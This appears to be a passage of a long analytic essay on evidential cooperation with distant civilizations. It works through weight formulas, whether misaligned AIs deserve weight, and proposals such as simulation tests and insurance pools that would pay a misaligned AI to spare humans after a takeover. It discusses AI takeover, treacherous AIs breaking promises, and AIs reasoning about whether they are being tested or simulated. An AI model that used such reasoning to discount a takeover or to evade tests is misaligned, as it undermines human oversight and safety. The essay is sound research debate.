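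If we benefit ourselves, each civilization *i* becomes more likely, by *c*(*i*), to benefit itself by *x* units. We value that benefit at *x* × *v*(*i*), so the total is *x* × Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*). If we instead benefit a random civilization, each of the others becomes more likely, by *c*(*i*), to do the same. We value a gift to a random civilization at *f* whoever makes it, so the total is *f* × Σ *c*(*i*). Our own act is one term in each sum and is negligible in a large enough universe.

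We should therefore benefit ourselves only if *x* is greater than

*w* = *f* × Σ *c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*),

which is the weight. The top of the fraction counts every civilization we influence. The bottom counts each of them only to the extent that it shares our values. The fraction is therefore at least 1, and ECL can't lower the weight we already gave to others.

In Chi and Aldred's simple case of a million agents, 10,000 share your values, so *f* is 0.01. Your influence is 0.002 over each of them and 0.001 over each of the other 990,000. The top of the fraction is therefore 20 + 990 = 1,010, and the bottom is 20. The weight is 0.01 × 1,010/20, or about 0.5, compared with 0.01 without ECL.

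Finnveden then rewrites the formula to separate what we care about anyway from what cooperation adds. Let *a* be our average influence over civilizations when each counts in proportion to its overlap with us, and let *b* be the average when each counts in proportion to its lack of overlap:

*a* = Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ *v*(*i*) and *b* = Σ *c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ (1 − *v*(*i*)).

The overlaps add up to *Nf*, and the shortfalls from full overlap add up to *N*(1 − *f*). So Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) equals *aNf*, and Σ *c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) equals *bN*(1 − *f*). Adding the two gives Σ *c*(*i*). Putting these into the formula for the weight gives

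*w* = *f* × [*aNf* + *bN*(1 − *f*)] / *aNf* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *b*/*a*.

The ratio *b*/*a* is our relative influence, which deals between paperclip-makers and staple-makers also depended on. The formula multiplies this ratio by 1 − *f* and adds the result to our existing concern for others. Someone who already cares a great deal about alien values gains little further reason to help them. For someone who hardly cares, the new weight is close to *b*/*a*, which could be many times the weight they gave those values before.

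### Finnveden's numbers

Finnveden estimates *f* by considering what he might value after long reflection. He gives a one-third chance to fairly simple values, such as a version of hedonism on which pleasure is what matters, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would want the same thing. He gives a two-thirds chance to complex values that depend on the accidents of human evolution, in which case he would care about benefits to aliens 10 percent as much as about benefits to his own values. The average is

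1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.18.

Finnveden guesses one third for relative influence, though he feels "pretty clueless" about it. The weight is then 0.18 + 0.82 × 1/3, or about 0.45, so ECL makes a benefit to a random evolved civilization about 2.5 times as valuable. He calls the inputs terrible and expects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

The table shows the weight for other inputs, with the increase due to ECL in brackets.

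| Average overlap | Relative influence 1% | Relative influence 10% | Relative influence 33% | Relative influence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.02 (2 times) | 0.11 (11 times) | 0.34 (34 times) | 1 (100 times) |
| **5%** | 0.06 (1.2 times) | 0.15 (2.9 times) | 0.37 (7.3 times) | 1 (20 times) |
| **18%** | 0.19 (1.05 times) | 0.26 (1.5 times) | 0.45 (2.5 times) | 1 (5.6 times) |
| **33%** | 0.34 (1.02 times) | 0.40 (1.2 times) | 0.56 (1.7 times) | 1 (3 times) |

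The increase is largest where overlap is small, but the starting value there can be close to zero. The weight is more useful than the increase for deciding what to work on, and unless overlap is high, it depends mostly on relative influence. The increase can't exceed 1/*f* as long as we have no more influence over strangers than over those who share our values. It can therefore reach the top of Finnveden's range only if average overlap is 10 percent or less, well below his own estimate.

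The figure of one third has little support. Finnveden cites Oesterheld's argument that rationality is independent of values and Treutlein's wager on high correlations, but a reader objected that the wager doesn't favour correlation with agents whose values differ from ours. Finnveden guessed at least 10 percent for humans with different values. If aliens are less like us than other humans are, a figure near 10 percent seems at least as reasonable as one third. ECL would then multiply the value of helping them by about 1.5, the bottom of his range. DiGiovanni expects much stronger correlation with like-minded agents. If that meant a relative influence of 1 percent, ECL would raise the value of helping aliens by only about 5 percent.

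Finnveden also averages over moral theories, a choice he says is by no means obviously right. If he instead calculates the results separately for simple and complex values and then averages them, the weight stays the same but the increase changes. It is about 1.7 times if his values turn out simple and 4 times if they turn out complex, which averages to 3.2 rather than 2.5.

### Whether other civilizations face the same choice

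Finnveden assumes that other civilizations have options corresponding to ours, which he calls "a bit shaky". In his example, we choose between giving slightly more priority to alignment and giving slightly more to making AIs cooperative towards distant civilizations. If others face the same choice and see similar stakes in it, their decisions could plausibly mirror ours. He thinks this might also be true if their options look quite different, as long as they are weighing a benefit to their own values against a benefit to many values and making similar calculations.

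The formula also assumes that our opportunity to help others is typical. Suppose we can give a random civilization 1 unit, but the typical civilization making the corresponding choice can give only half a unit for the same sacrifice. The weight then falls by half, from 0.45 to about 0.23, even if our own opportunity is exceptional, because nearly all of the value comes from what the others do.

We can't influence a civilization that cares only about its own region. It has no reason to take part in ECL, so its *c*(*i*) is 0 and it drops out of both sums. ECL therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor however many such civilizations exist, which makes Finnveden more comfortable with the shaky assumption. But the weight itself can still change. If half of the civilizations that might receive our help were beyond our influence and wanted nothing that we value, average overlap would fall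 from 0.18 to 0.09. ECL would still multiply it by 2.5, giving a weight of about 0.23. A project that helps everyone is therefore worth less than one that reaches the civilizations taking part.

### Aliens who would use the space instead

If humans went extinct without building an AI that outlived them, other civilizations would eventually settle some of the space that humans would have reached. The more weight those civilizations' values get, the smaller the loss. Caring about aliens therefore makes it less important to prevent extinction from causes such as pandemics. This affects how alignment compares with preventing such extinctions, its main rival as a priority among people concerned with the long-term future.

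Finnveden estimates that if humanity went extinct, only about a third of the space we could have reached first would stay empty. Intelligent life might also evolve on Earth again. If there is a one-third chance that it doesn't, the expected share of space that nobody would use is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11 percent. Human extinction would therefore lose roughly a tenth of the future's value even for someone who cared as much about alien values as about their own.

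With a weight of 0.45, the loss is much larger. The other 89 percent of space would be worth 0.89 × 0.45, or about 40 percent of what humanity could have achieved with all of it, a loss of about 60 percent. Without ECL, the weight would be 0.18 and the loss about 84 percent. So ECL reduces the loss from extinction by a little under a third, consistent with Finnveden's view that the reduction is unlikely to exceed half. This assumes that the newcomers keep control of their own AIs and that twice as much space is worth twice as much. Finnveden notes that the argument is weaker for values that don't scale with space in this way.

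The gain comes from distant civilizations making the corresponding decision. Finnveden imagines aliens who move resources from preventing extinction to preventing an AI takeover, which lowers their risk of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points and raises their risk of extinction by 0.1001 points. Their combined risk rises very slightly, but in one case in a thousand they leave behind empty space instead of a region controlled by an AI. If their neighbours have values like ours, the exchange benefits our values.

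### How much our choices reveal about AIs

Finnveden's estimate of 0.45 leaves out misaligned AIs. The argument for including them is that if we give some weight to what distant AIs want, this may be evidence that they give some weight to what we want. The distant AIs that might reciprocate in this way are ones that have already taken over from their makers. Earth's future AI would receive help under this argument but would not reciprocate.

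Finnveden considers cooperation with misaligned AIs more speculative than cooperation with evolved aliens, because AIs probably differ more from us both in their minds and in the decisions they face. A human deciding whether to work on alignment has little power and may soon lose it, while an AI that already controls a region of space has no use for such work and is deciding what to do with its resources. These are the same choice only under a very abstract description, such as deciding whether to help values that one doesn't share. Finnveden says that after further thought he might find cooperation with misaligned AIs no less reasonable than cooperation with evolved species.

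One could argue that AIs are better partners than evolved species because they are more likely to accept the right decision theory. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden raises the possibility that hardly anyone reasons evidentially before advanced AI arrives, while many AIs do. Suppose that 1 percent of people like us and 50 percent of misaligned AIs are evidential reasoners. Each evidential reasoner has an influence of 0.1 over evidential reasoners of its own kind and 0.02 over those of the other kind, and nobody influences those who don't reason evidentially. The table shows an evidential reasoner's average influence over each population.

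| | Over people like us | Over misaligned AIs | Other kind relative to own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person like us** | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| **A misaligned AI** | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

A person would have ten times as much influence over the average AI as over the average person, but the AI would see hardly any reason to help people, since so few of them would respond. A deal depends on the product of the two ratios in the last column, 10 × 0.004 = 0.04. This equals (0.02/0.1)², so the proportions of evidential reasoners cancel out, and AIs' greater interest in ECL wouldn't make up for their being unlike us. If both sides were equally good at helping each other, each would have to provide more than five units for every unit it gave up.

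Influence can also run in only one direction, as in the circle of Alice, Bob and Carol, where each does best to pay the person who can influence them. Finnveden shows how differences in knowledge could produce such a circle. If each person, before choosing, learns what the person on their right has done, they have little influence over that person but may have a good deal over the person on their left.

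A misaligned AI might know far more about people like us than we know about AIs, because it could have studied its makers and inferred how evolved species tend to respond to arguments for cooperation. Its choice would then give it little further evidence about ours. If distant AIs saw no way to influence our choices, we would have no reason of this kind to help them, even if our choices were good evidence about theirs.

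### Why distant AIs add little

Finnveden concludes that cooperation with distant AIs would at most double the value of projects that benefit distant civilizations in general. He doesn't expect civilizations under misaligned AIs to greatly outnumber those whose values come from evolved species. Including them therefore adds a group of roughly the same size whose members deserve no more weight. If evolved civilizations have a weight of 0.45 and AIs a weight of 0.1, the value of such a project rises by 0.1/0.45, or about 22 percent.

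The division into evolved species and the AIs they build might leave out stranger kinds of beings. Finnveden finds the division fairly natural, since any intelligence that evolves may later design other minds. Stranger beings make little difference if they neither help nor harm anyone in our kind of world. But he accepts that his calculations would miss most of what matters if most of the good we could do by influencing an AI came from its effects on such beings.

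### The discount on a takeover

If we should give weight to the values of misaligned AIs, an AI takeover on Earth isn't a total loss, because the AI will at least achieve what it wants. Finnveden accepts that this could be a reason to give slightly less priority to preventing takeover, but he thinks it is unlikely to make that work less than half as useful.

His main reason is that we should discount an AI's values to reflect our weaker influence over AIs that share them. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give a random AI's values more than half the weight of our own. The argument also applies mainly to AIs that have universe-wide values and accept ECL, and misaligned AIs might have neither trait by default. Even an AI with both traits would have to want things that many distant AIs also want, or few of those AIs would have a reason to benefit us in return.

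An illustrative calculation shows how these conditions reduce the discount. Suppose an aligned successor would be worth 100 units and humans place no value on the AI's goals themselves. The first weight above zero is the most Finnveden would expect, and the probabilities after it are invented.

| Assumption added in each row | Weight on the AI's values | Cost of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **ECL gives us no reason to care about AI values** | 0 | 100 |
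| **We give AI values half the weight of our own** | 0.5 | 50 |
| **The AI has a 50% chance of having universe-wide values** | 0.25 | 75 |
| **If it has them, there is a 50% chance that it accepts ECL** | 0.125 | 87.5 |
| **There is a 50% chance that our choices are evidence about AIs' choices at all** | 0.0625 | about 94 |

With a starting weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cost in the last row would be about 99. Universe-wide values and acceptance of ECL might go together, since an AI that cares only about its own region has no reason to accept ECL. If every AI with universe-wide values accepted it, the third and fourth rows would both show a cost of 75. But it is hard to find plausible inputs that bring the cost near 50, because that requires the highest weight and near certainty about everything else.

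The weight already includes the help we expect from distant AIs in return. Someone who uses the weight to lower their estimate of how bad a takeover would be would count that help twice if they also added it to humanity's gains.

Finnveden points out that ECL also lowers the priority of preventing other kinds of extinction, so the two reductions partly cancel when we compare the two kinds of work. With the figures above, the reduction for extinction is larger. Before ECL, the loss is 100 from a takeover and 84 from extinction, so a takeover is about 1.2 times as bad. With ECL, the loss from extinction falls to 60. If the loss from a takeover falls to 87.5, a takeover is now about 1.5 times as bad. The loss from extinction falls more because extinction leaves room for evolved aliens, who are our more likely partners, while an AI that expanded as far as humans could would leave them none of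 that space. Alignment would therefore become somewhat less valuable in itself but more valuable relative to preventing pandemics.

### Unaligned AIs that might deserve the future

These estimates concern a typical misaligned AI, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that some unaligned AIs might be much better. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth more than 90. If extinction is worth 40, because aliens would use most of the space, a good successor must be worth more than 94.

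Christiano doesn't think that most AIs would meet this standard. He finds it as accurate to compare AI to a corporation as to a child, which is the comparison that people who are happy to leave the future to AI tend to make. A future in which an automated PepsiCo spreads through space maximizing something like profit might have moral value, but this is far from obvious. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether its preferences are good ones to satisfy. We could owe a conscious AI decent treatment without wanting it to run the universe. He worries that people will confuse the two, especially once developers can design AIs to attract sympathy.

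Christiano's positive case starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in poverty who can do nothing for him, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels similarly about aliens. If alignment is difficult, we may be in a similar position with an unaligned AI. We have all the power because we got here first, and using it to keep every such AI from existing might lead to extinction or to an AI that nobody would be happy with. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control. Christiano would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilizations as we do, but he says there are almost certainly differences.

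#### An exchange of planets

To remove those differences, Christiano imagines an admittedly implausible way of building an AI. We simulate a planet like Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilization slightly less advanced than ours. Then we show its members the real world and give them control of it. Since they run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, they would soon overtake us. They would be safe from ecological disaster and would find alignment easier because they would think nearly as fast as the AIs they built.

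If every civilization did this, each would give up its planet and get another one inside somebody else's simulation. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent risk of extinction. But a selfish civilization could keep its own planet and take a second one. He therefore proposes releasing only civilizations that would themselves hand over control. The builders could test for this by simulating individuals and groups making the relevant decisions. If only one civilization in ten passed, they would have to try about ten times, which would take ten times the resources.

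Christiano thinks that even a causal decision theorist should find this bargain attractive. We may lose a lot by releasing the aliens if we are outside the simulation, but we can't be sure that we are, and if we are inside, being willing to release them is how we get out. He adds that this depends on how well the simulators can judge our intentions, and on whether a civilization could pass the test and then break its side of the bargain.

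This proposal avoids the main weakness in the case for cooperating with AIs. The successor is an evolved civilization facing the same decision as its builders, so our choice could be good evidence about what similar civilizations do. But the argument doesn't extend to an AI that results from an ordinary failed attempt at alignment. Nobody would have tested whether such an AI would do the same for others, and its mind might have little in common with ours.

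#### Objections in the replies

One commenter pointed out that the test has to cover several successive handovers. A civilization that would hand its planet to just anyone is no better than a random choice, so we need one that would choose its successor carefully, and whose successor would do the same. Control might pass along a chain of civilizations until one of them aligned its AI or died out. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of aligning its AI, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 70 percent chance of passing control to a similar civilization. The chance that an aligned AI eventually takes control is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67 percent. If each civilization instead has a 30 percent chance of mistakenly choosing a selfish successor and a 40 percent chance of choosing a similar one, the figure falls to about 33 percent.

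The commenter doubted that we could judge aliens well enough. A complete simulation has to use less computing power than its builders have, so if each civilization insisted on one, control could only pass to smaller and smaller civilizations. The builders would have to predict the aliens' behavior in a situation the builders couldn't fully reproduce, which the commenter suggested might be about as hard as alignment itself. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could observe the aliens under a huge range of conditions, show them fake results of expensive experiments and even recruit some of them as advisers, but the two did not settle the matter.

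Another objection was that a good successor is really an aligned one. If we would be glad to see a simulated civilization in charge, presumably that is because we expect its values to resemble ours. This disagreement is partly about the word "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, so by his definition an AI with admirable goals of its own would be unaligned. But handing over control can also be worthwhile when the successor's values are alien to us, because doing so may be evidence that aliens elsewhere hand control to civilizations like ours. Another commenter called such successors indirectly good, and called those that do what we value here directly good. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, though he found the distinction muddled.

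The same commenter asked whether Christiano was counting the golden rule twice, once as part of his values and once as a consequence of his decision theory. Christiano agreed that this could happen. His intuition came before any separation between values and decision theory, and if decision theory explained that intuition, it would be weaker evidence that he values aliens for their own sake.

The worry also applies to Finnveden's formula, which adds concern for others' values to the reasons from ECL. Suppose the 10 percent he allows for aliens under complex values reflects only a sense that one should treat them as one would like to be treated. Removing it lowers average overlap from 0.18 to 0.11 and the weight from 0.45 to 0.41. The correction is small because most of the weight comes from relative influence.

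Other replies discussed AIs whose success would have negative value. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of worker minds that could feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them. If its goals had an overlap of −0.2 with ours, the loss from a takeover would be 120 units rather than 100, before any discount. Another commenter argued that an expanding AI without moral value could be much worse than a nuclear war that destroyed humanity, since it might take over space where valuable alien life would otherwise exist.

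Christiano tentatively guessed that what unaligned AIs do would be good enough, on their own terms, to recover 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could reduce this to nothing or raise it above 90 percent. He regards a good unaligned successor as a backup plan in case alignment proves too hard, and would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably good. With an aligned AI, people could take their time deciding what they wanted, and could still choose to give the aliens a share.

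## Whether distant civilizations would pay a misaligned AI to spare humans

A misaligned AI that did not care about humans might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. Civilizations that solved alignment and now control large regions of space are the most likely to make such an offer. Some would be alien, and others might be human, in quantum branches where our history went better. They could advance the AI's goals in their regions, for instance by making paperclips, on the condition that it lets its creators live.

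This is a form of acausal trade. The paperclips would never reach the AI, so the offer appeals only to one with universe-wide values.

The AI might need little in return for sparing humans, because it would give up so little. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, estimates that a whole star system is about one part in 10²⁴ of what an AI from Earth could reach. A civilization with similar resources could compensate the AI many times over using only a tiny fraction of them.

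### Why cooperative agents need not be kind

Soares argued in 2022 that people wrongly expect agents who follow decision theories like his to be friendly to one another. Such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the agent decides. Humans who build a paperclip-maximizer by accident resemble the rock. Their choice to build it didn't depend on foreseeing that it would repay them, so it gains nothing by repaying them.

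Humans might try to make their choice depend on the AI's. Suppose they keep it locked up and will release it only if it would later give them half the universe. They study its code, estimate a 50 percent chance that it would keep the bargain, accept those odds, and release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI gains more by keeping everything. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify such a bargain could probably build an aligned one instead. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

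Humans can't pay the AI out of what it gives them. If it hands over half the universe and they give back 1 percent of the universe, it ends up with 51 percent instead of all of it. The payment has to come from resources the AI couldn't have taken for itself.

Soares concedes that outside buyers might pay a misaligned AI to preserve humans. An AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans and give the revived people somewhere to live. He regards payment from beyond causal reach as a more complicated version of the same hope, and one that makes wishful thinking easier. Either way, he says, humans would owe their survival to the compassion of aliens. He also doubts that distant benefactors would spend their resources on humans when they have so much else to spend them on.

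### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) replies to Soares with a specific offer. A civilization that solves alignment runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, otherwise leave people alone, and change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. An AI that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

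An AI that takes over the real Earth could not rule out that it is being tested. Let *p* be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. If it wants as many real paperclips as possible, sparing humans gains it 10 planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. It should spare them if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

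Matolcsi says the offer is genuine, despite the title, because lucky civilizations do pay to rescue unlucky ones. He would reduce the payment of 10 planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would pay 2 planets if it permanently left only some humans alive and free, and up to 10 extra for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to.

Several people who replied thought the simulations added nothing, because an AI that cares about the universe as a whole would compare how many paperclips exist under each policy. A million simulations that each give it 10 planets would be worth the same to it as one accurate prediction that gets it 10 million planets. Matolcsi agrees about such an AI, but he thinks the first AI to take over might be closer to a causal decision theorist. That AI would have an ordinary reason to behave well if it thought someone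 might be testing it.

He also suggests asking for more from an AI that wants only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor, give it a 50 percent chance if it merely spared humans, and at most 25 percent otherwise. In principle, this could recover nearly the whole universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that an AI open to this offer would be open to similar offers from everyone else. Competition among simulators would let the AI demand more, so humans couldn't expect to get so much for so little.

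### What sparing Earth would cost

An AI that spared Earth may lose more by delaying its expansion than by giving up the planet itself. It could expand sooner if it turned the whole Earth into factories for spacecraft, and delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Expanding aliens might also claim space in the meantime. They are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have arrived already, so Matolcsi estimates the total loss from a year's delay at one part in 100 million at most. The loss could be smaller if the AI built its factories on Mars, or needed the time to think anyway.

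Someone would probably be willing to pay that much. If eight billion people each received an equal share of the universe, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the cost could be higher because a delay also gives humans time to build a rival AI.

What each successful civilization must pay depends on how many failed ones it has to cover. If a fraction *q* of civilizations succeed, there are (1 − *q*)/*q* failed civilizations for each successful one. The table shows the share of resources each successful civilization would have to spend, assuming that all civilizations have equal resources, every failed one is rescued, and the payers can produce what the AIs want with as few resources as the AIs could.

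| Civilizations that solve alignment | Failures per success | Share needed to buy each failure a star system | Share needed to cover a year's delay for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 100 million |
| **15%** | 5.7 | 1 in 1.8 × 10²³ | 1 in 18 million |
| **0.1%** | 999 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| **1 in 10 billion** | 10 billion | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 100 times all it has |

The scheme takes few resources unless success at aligning AI is extremely rare, and Soares thinks it may be that rare among the people with the most reason to help us.

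### Rescue by other versions of ourselves

People in quantum branches that split from ours recently would remember us, or be us, and might gladly pay. But a 20 percent chance of solving alignment doesn't mean that 20 percent of these branches solve it. The problem may be so hard that almost all fail, or so easy that almost all succeed, and we may not know which. Soares imagines that we fail, and that success would have required 75 even-odds quantum events to turn out differently. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², would then survive. By his rough calculation, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the branches that failed, even if they spent everything.

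Branches that split off earlier include more survivors. But those survivors are less closely related to us and have many more failed branches to care about.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that such long odds conflict with Soares's own decision to work on AI safety. Quantum events a few decades ago helped determine who was born. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one in 10 billion, a few such events changed the odds by vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 quantum events would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but guessed that saving a doomed Earth starting from today would take more.

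Given the reply, one in 2⁷⁵ looks much too pessimistic for branches that split off decades ago, but the reply doesn't show that the survivors would have enough resources for a rescue. Greenblatt acknowledged that trade would be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion survived. The table shows that, at that survival rate, the survivors could offer enough to secure a star system for every failed branch, but not enough to compensate for a year's delay in each.

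### Mutual insurance

Greenblatt's alternative involves many civilizations, mostly alien rather than close relatives, that face the same danger and don't yet know how competent they are. Each adopts the policy that, if it succeeds, it will spend a small share of its resources rescuing others that had the same policy and failed. This extends the earlier bargain between A and B to many civilizations. They don't have to work out the details now, provided that the successful ones are updateless and later honour the policy.

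This pool could survive a high failure rate. Greenblatt argues that even if takeover looks 85 percent likely for each member, it would be surprising if more than 99.9 percent of them failed. Soares summarizes the proposal with similar figures. He supposes that one member in a thousand succeeds, that successful members spend a millionth of their resources, and that distance, transaction costs and outbidding other buyers reduce the amount by another factor of a thousand. Each failed civilization then gets a trillionth of a universe.

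A trillionth amounts to about a trillion star systems, far more than humans need to live on. But at Ord's rate of loss, a delay of less than two days would lose as much. So the insurance would easily be enough for an AI that could avoid using Earth, but not for one that needed the planet for its first factories. Greenblatt adds that the AI has to make most of the sacrifice during and just after the takeover, when it may still be bad at predicting what distant civilizations will do.

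#### Whether the pool would admit us

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. Healthy people might give him charity, but they wouldn't insure him. Similarly, a competent civilization that thought a little longer would see that it was in no danger and had no reason to join. Greenblatt answers that the smoker would have wanted to join at age 10, before he started smoking, and so would everyone else. Soares finds this suspicious because the offer doesn't hold for anyone who thinks too carefully about it. He expects competent civilizations to find better insurance, such as a deal with whatever AI their own rebels might launch.

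A high risk of failure doesn't by itself justify excluding a member, because the member can promise to pay more if it succeeds. If rescue costs one part in 100 million, a member with a 1 percent chance of success could cover its expected cost by promising 99 times that, or about one part in a million. Greenblatt likewise expects riskier civilizations to pay higher rates. But a member that is certain to fail has nothing to promise, and Soares's smoker is close to that position.

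Failures that happen together are a more serious problem, as they were for A and B. If all members succeed or fail together, the pool has resources only when no member needs them. Soares thinks something close to this is plausible, since a much wiser civilization might solve a problem that every civilization like ours fails to solve. Greenblatt guesses that even in the worst tenth of cases, about 30 percent of civilizations in our position would avoid a takeover. Whether the scheme works depends heavily on which of them is closer to the truth, and neither has much evidence.

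#### Who would actually pay

Humans today can't identify distant aliens or rescue them. One commenter points out that other civilizations would therefore be making the deal with our aligned successor, in worlds where we build one. If we fail, they would be trading with an agent that doesn't exist in our world and, in the extreme case, doesn't exist in any world.

The commenter thinks they might do so anyway. They would value the successor's promises according to how likely its existence seemed before anyone worked out whether alignment was too hard for us. That might be 15 percent, even if it actually exists in only one in 2⁷⁵ branches. This also weakens Soares's complaint about offers that don't survive careful thought, because a civilization can hardly ignore its own incompetence while it reasons, but its aligned successor would reason well no matter how lucky its makers had been. The drawback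 is that this requires a strong form of updatelessness, in which agents keep bargains with partners that further thought has shown to be impossible.

The successor would also have to want to pay. Matolcsi plans to do so if he lives to see an aligned future, because he now fears for his family and friends. Wei Dai replied that this plan commits nobody, and compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that the share would matter more to future utilitarians, for whom twice the resources may be twice as good. An AI deciding whether to spare humans would have to allow for the possibility that the successor wouldn't pay, although a large enough payment could make up for that risk.

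### Finding one civilization among many

Surviving humans also might not know what to pay, since they can't tell whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that they can choose at random. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of misaligned AI, and each surviving civilization pays one kind. Only one survivor in a thousand pays any given kind, but that kind also rules only one failed civilization in a thousand, so the expected payment per failure is the same as if every survivor knew whom to pay.

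Soares's deeper worry was that the survivors might spread their payments over AIs that never existed. He compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but very hard to describe one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors can easily imagine a plausible failed civilization, but may be unable to pick out those that physics actually produced. Each bit of uncertainty halves the payment that reaches a real AI, so with 50 bits, about one part in 10¹⁵ would arrive.

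Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. If it can't tell whether it is a real AI or a plausible one in a simulation, it should accept an offer made to AIs that look like it. The survivors could even use real cases by hiding from an alien species in their own region, waiting until it lost control of its AI, and rewarding the AI if it spared its makers. The two men began arranging a $100 bet on the question, but before they settled the terms, Soares conceded in the comments that his argument was wrong.

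He kept a narrower objection. If a very capable AI could tell that it wasn't in a simulation, the survivors' buying power would fall sharply, except where they used real aliens. Those aliens wouldn't need to hide. They could offer any AI they met a star for a copy of its makers, and AIs that foresaw such offers would keep copies to sell. Soares expects such sales to matter more than insurance. They are ordinary trade between neighbours, so they don't depend on any controversial decision theory. But they wouldn't necessarily be good for humans, since some buyers might want human minds for their own purposes.

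### Lives and galaxies

Even if this trade works, the AI spares Earth but keeps nearly all the rest of the reachable universe. That avoids most of the loss from misalignment for someone who mainly wants the people now alive and their descendants to survive, but almost none of it for someone who wants that universe full of flourishing lives.

One commenter guesses that insurance has about a 30 percent chance of saving humanity if nothing requiring fewer resources does. If it saved everyone whenever it worked, the expected loss from a takeover would fall from 100 to 70 for a person who cares only about survival. The loss would stay at almost 100 for a person who cares only about galaxies, and fall to 85 for someone who gives equal weight to both.

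The figure of 70 is too optimistic because many people might die before any deal took effect. An AI racing to defeat its rivals could use weapons of mass destruction, and the threat of losing part of a 10-planet reward wouldn't deter it with the whole universe at stake. Matolcsi quotes Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He doesn't regard his proposal as a substitute for preventing a takeover.

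A total utilitarian would rather not take part, because they value each planet equally and the trade gives up 10 planets in one place to save one in another. This is less of a problem if they also give weight to the AI's own values. But the trade would use too few resources to affect how much alignment matters to them. If their successor used a hundred-thousandth of its resources on rescues and gained nothing in return, an aligned future would still keep 99.999 percent of its value.

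The resources for such trades come only from civilizations that solve alignment. If the civilizations in a pool put less effort into alignment because they expected rescue, and their success rate fell from 15 to 5 percent, each success would have to cover 19 failures instead of 5.7. A civilization that takes its own choices as evidence about what similar civilizations do should therefore expect the pool to have fewer resources if it neglects alignment. Habryka concludes that such trades multiply the value of success but leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The gap between success and failure could still shrink, which would weaken the case for alignment for someone who cares only about survival on this Earth.

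Someone who cares about survival everywhere may reach the opposite conclusion, depending on how many resources the pool has. If half of all civilizations succeed at alignment, the pool can easily cover every rescue, so one more success mostly saves its own people. If successes are too rare for the pool to rescue everyone, one more could also save many other civilizations, and aligning Earth's AI would be worth more than the lives on Earth.

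## Alignment compared with making AI cooperative towards other civilizations

People who want to gain from cooperation with distant civilizations can try to align AI, or they can try to make whatever AI ends up in charge of Earth's resources better at dealing with those civilizations, whether or not it shares human values. Both kinds of work need money and researchers, so someone has to decide which should get more.

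Chi and Aldred consider cooperative AI the main practical implication of ECL. We can't tell exactly which distant agents practise ECL or what each wants. But an AI that deals well with other value systems has a good chance of benefiting many of these agents, even if it is misaligned.

### Traits that would help distant agents

One of the desirable traits Finnveden lists in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) is freedom from spite. A spiteful AI wants other agents' preferences to go unsatisfied, so it harms them and turns down deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a deal would bring each side 10 units, but the AI counts every unit its partner gains as a loss of 1.5. The AI refuses because it values the deal at 10 − 15 = −5. Human sadism suggests that such preferences can arise naturally, and Finnveden finds it plausible that training an AI only on zero-sum games would encourage them.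 A mild desire for retribution might be acceptable if it discouraged bad behaviour without escalating conflicts.

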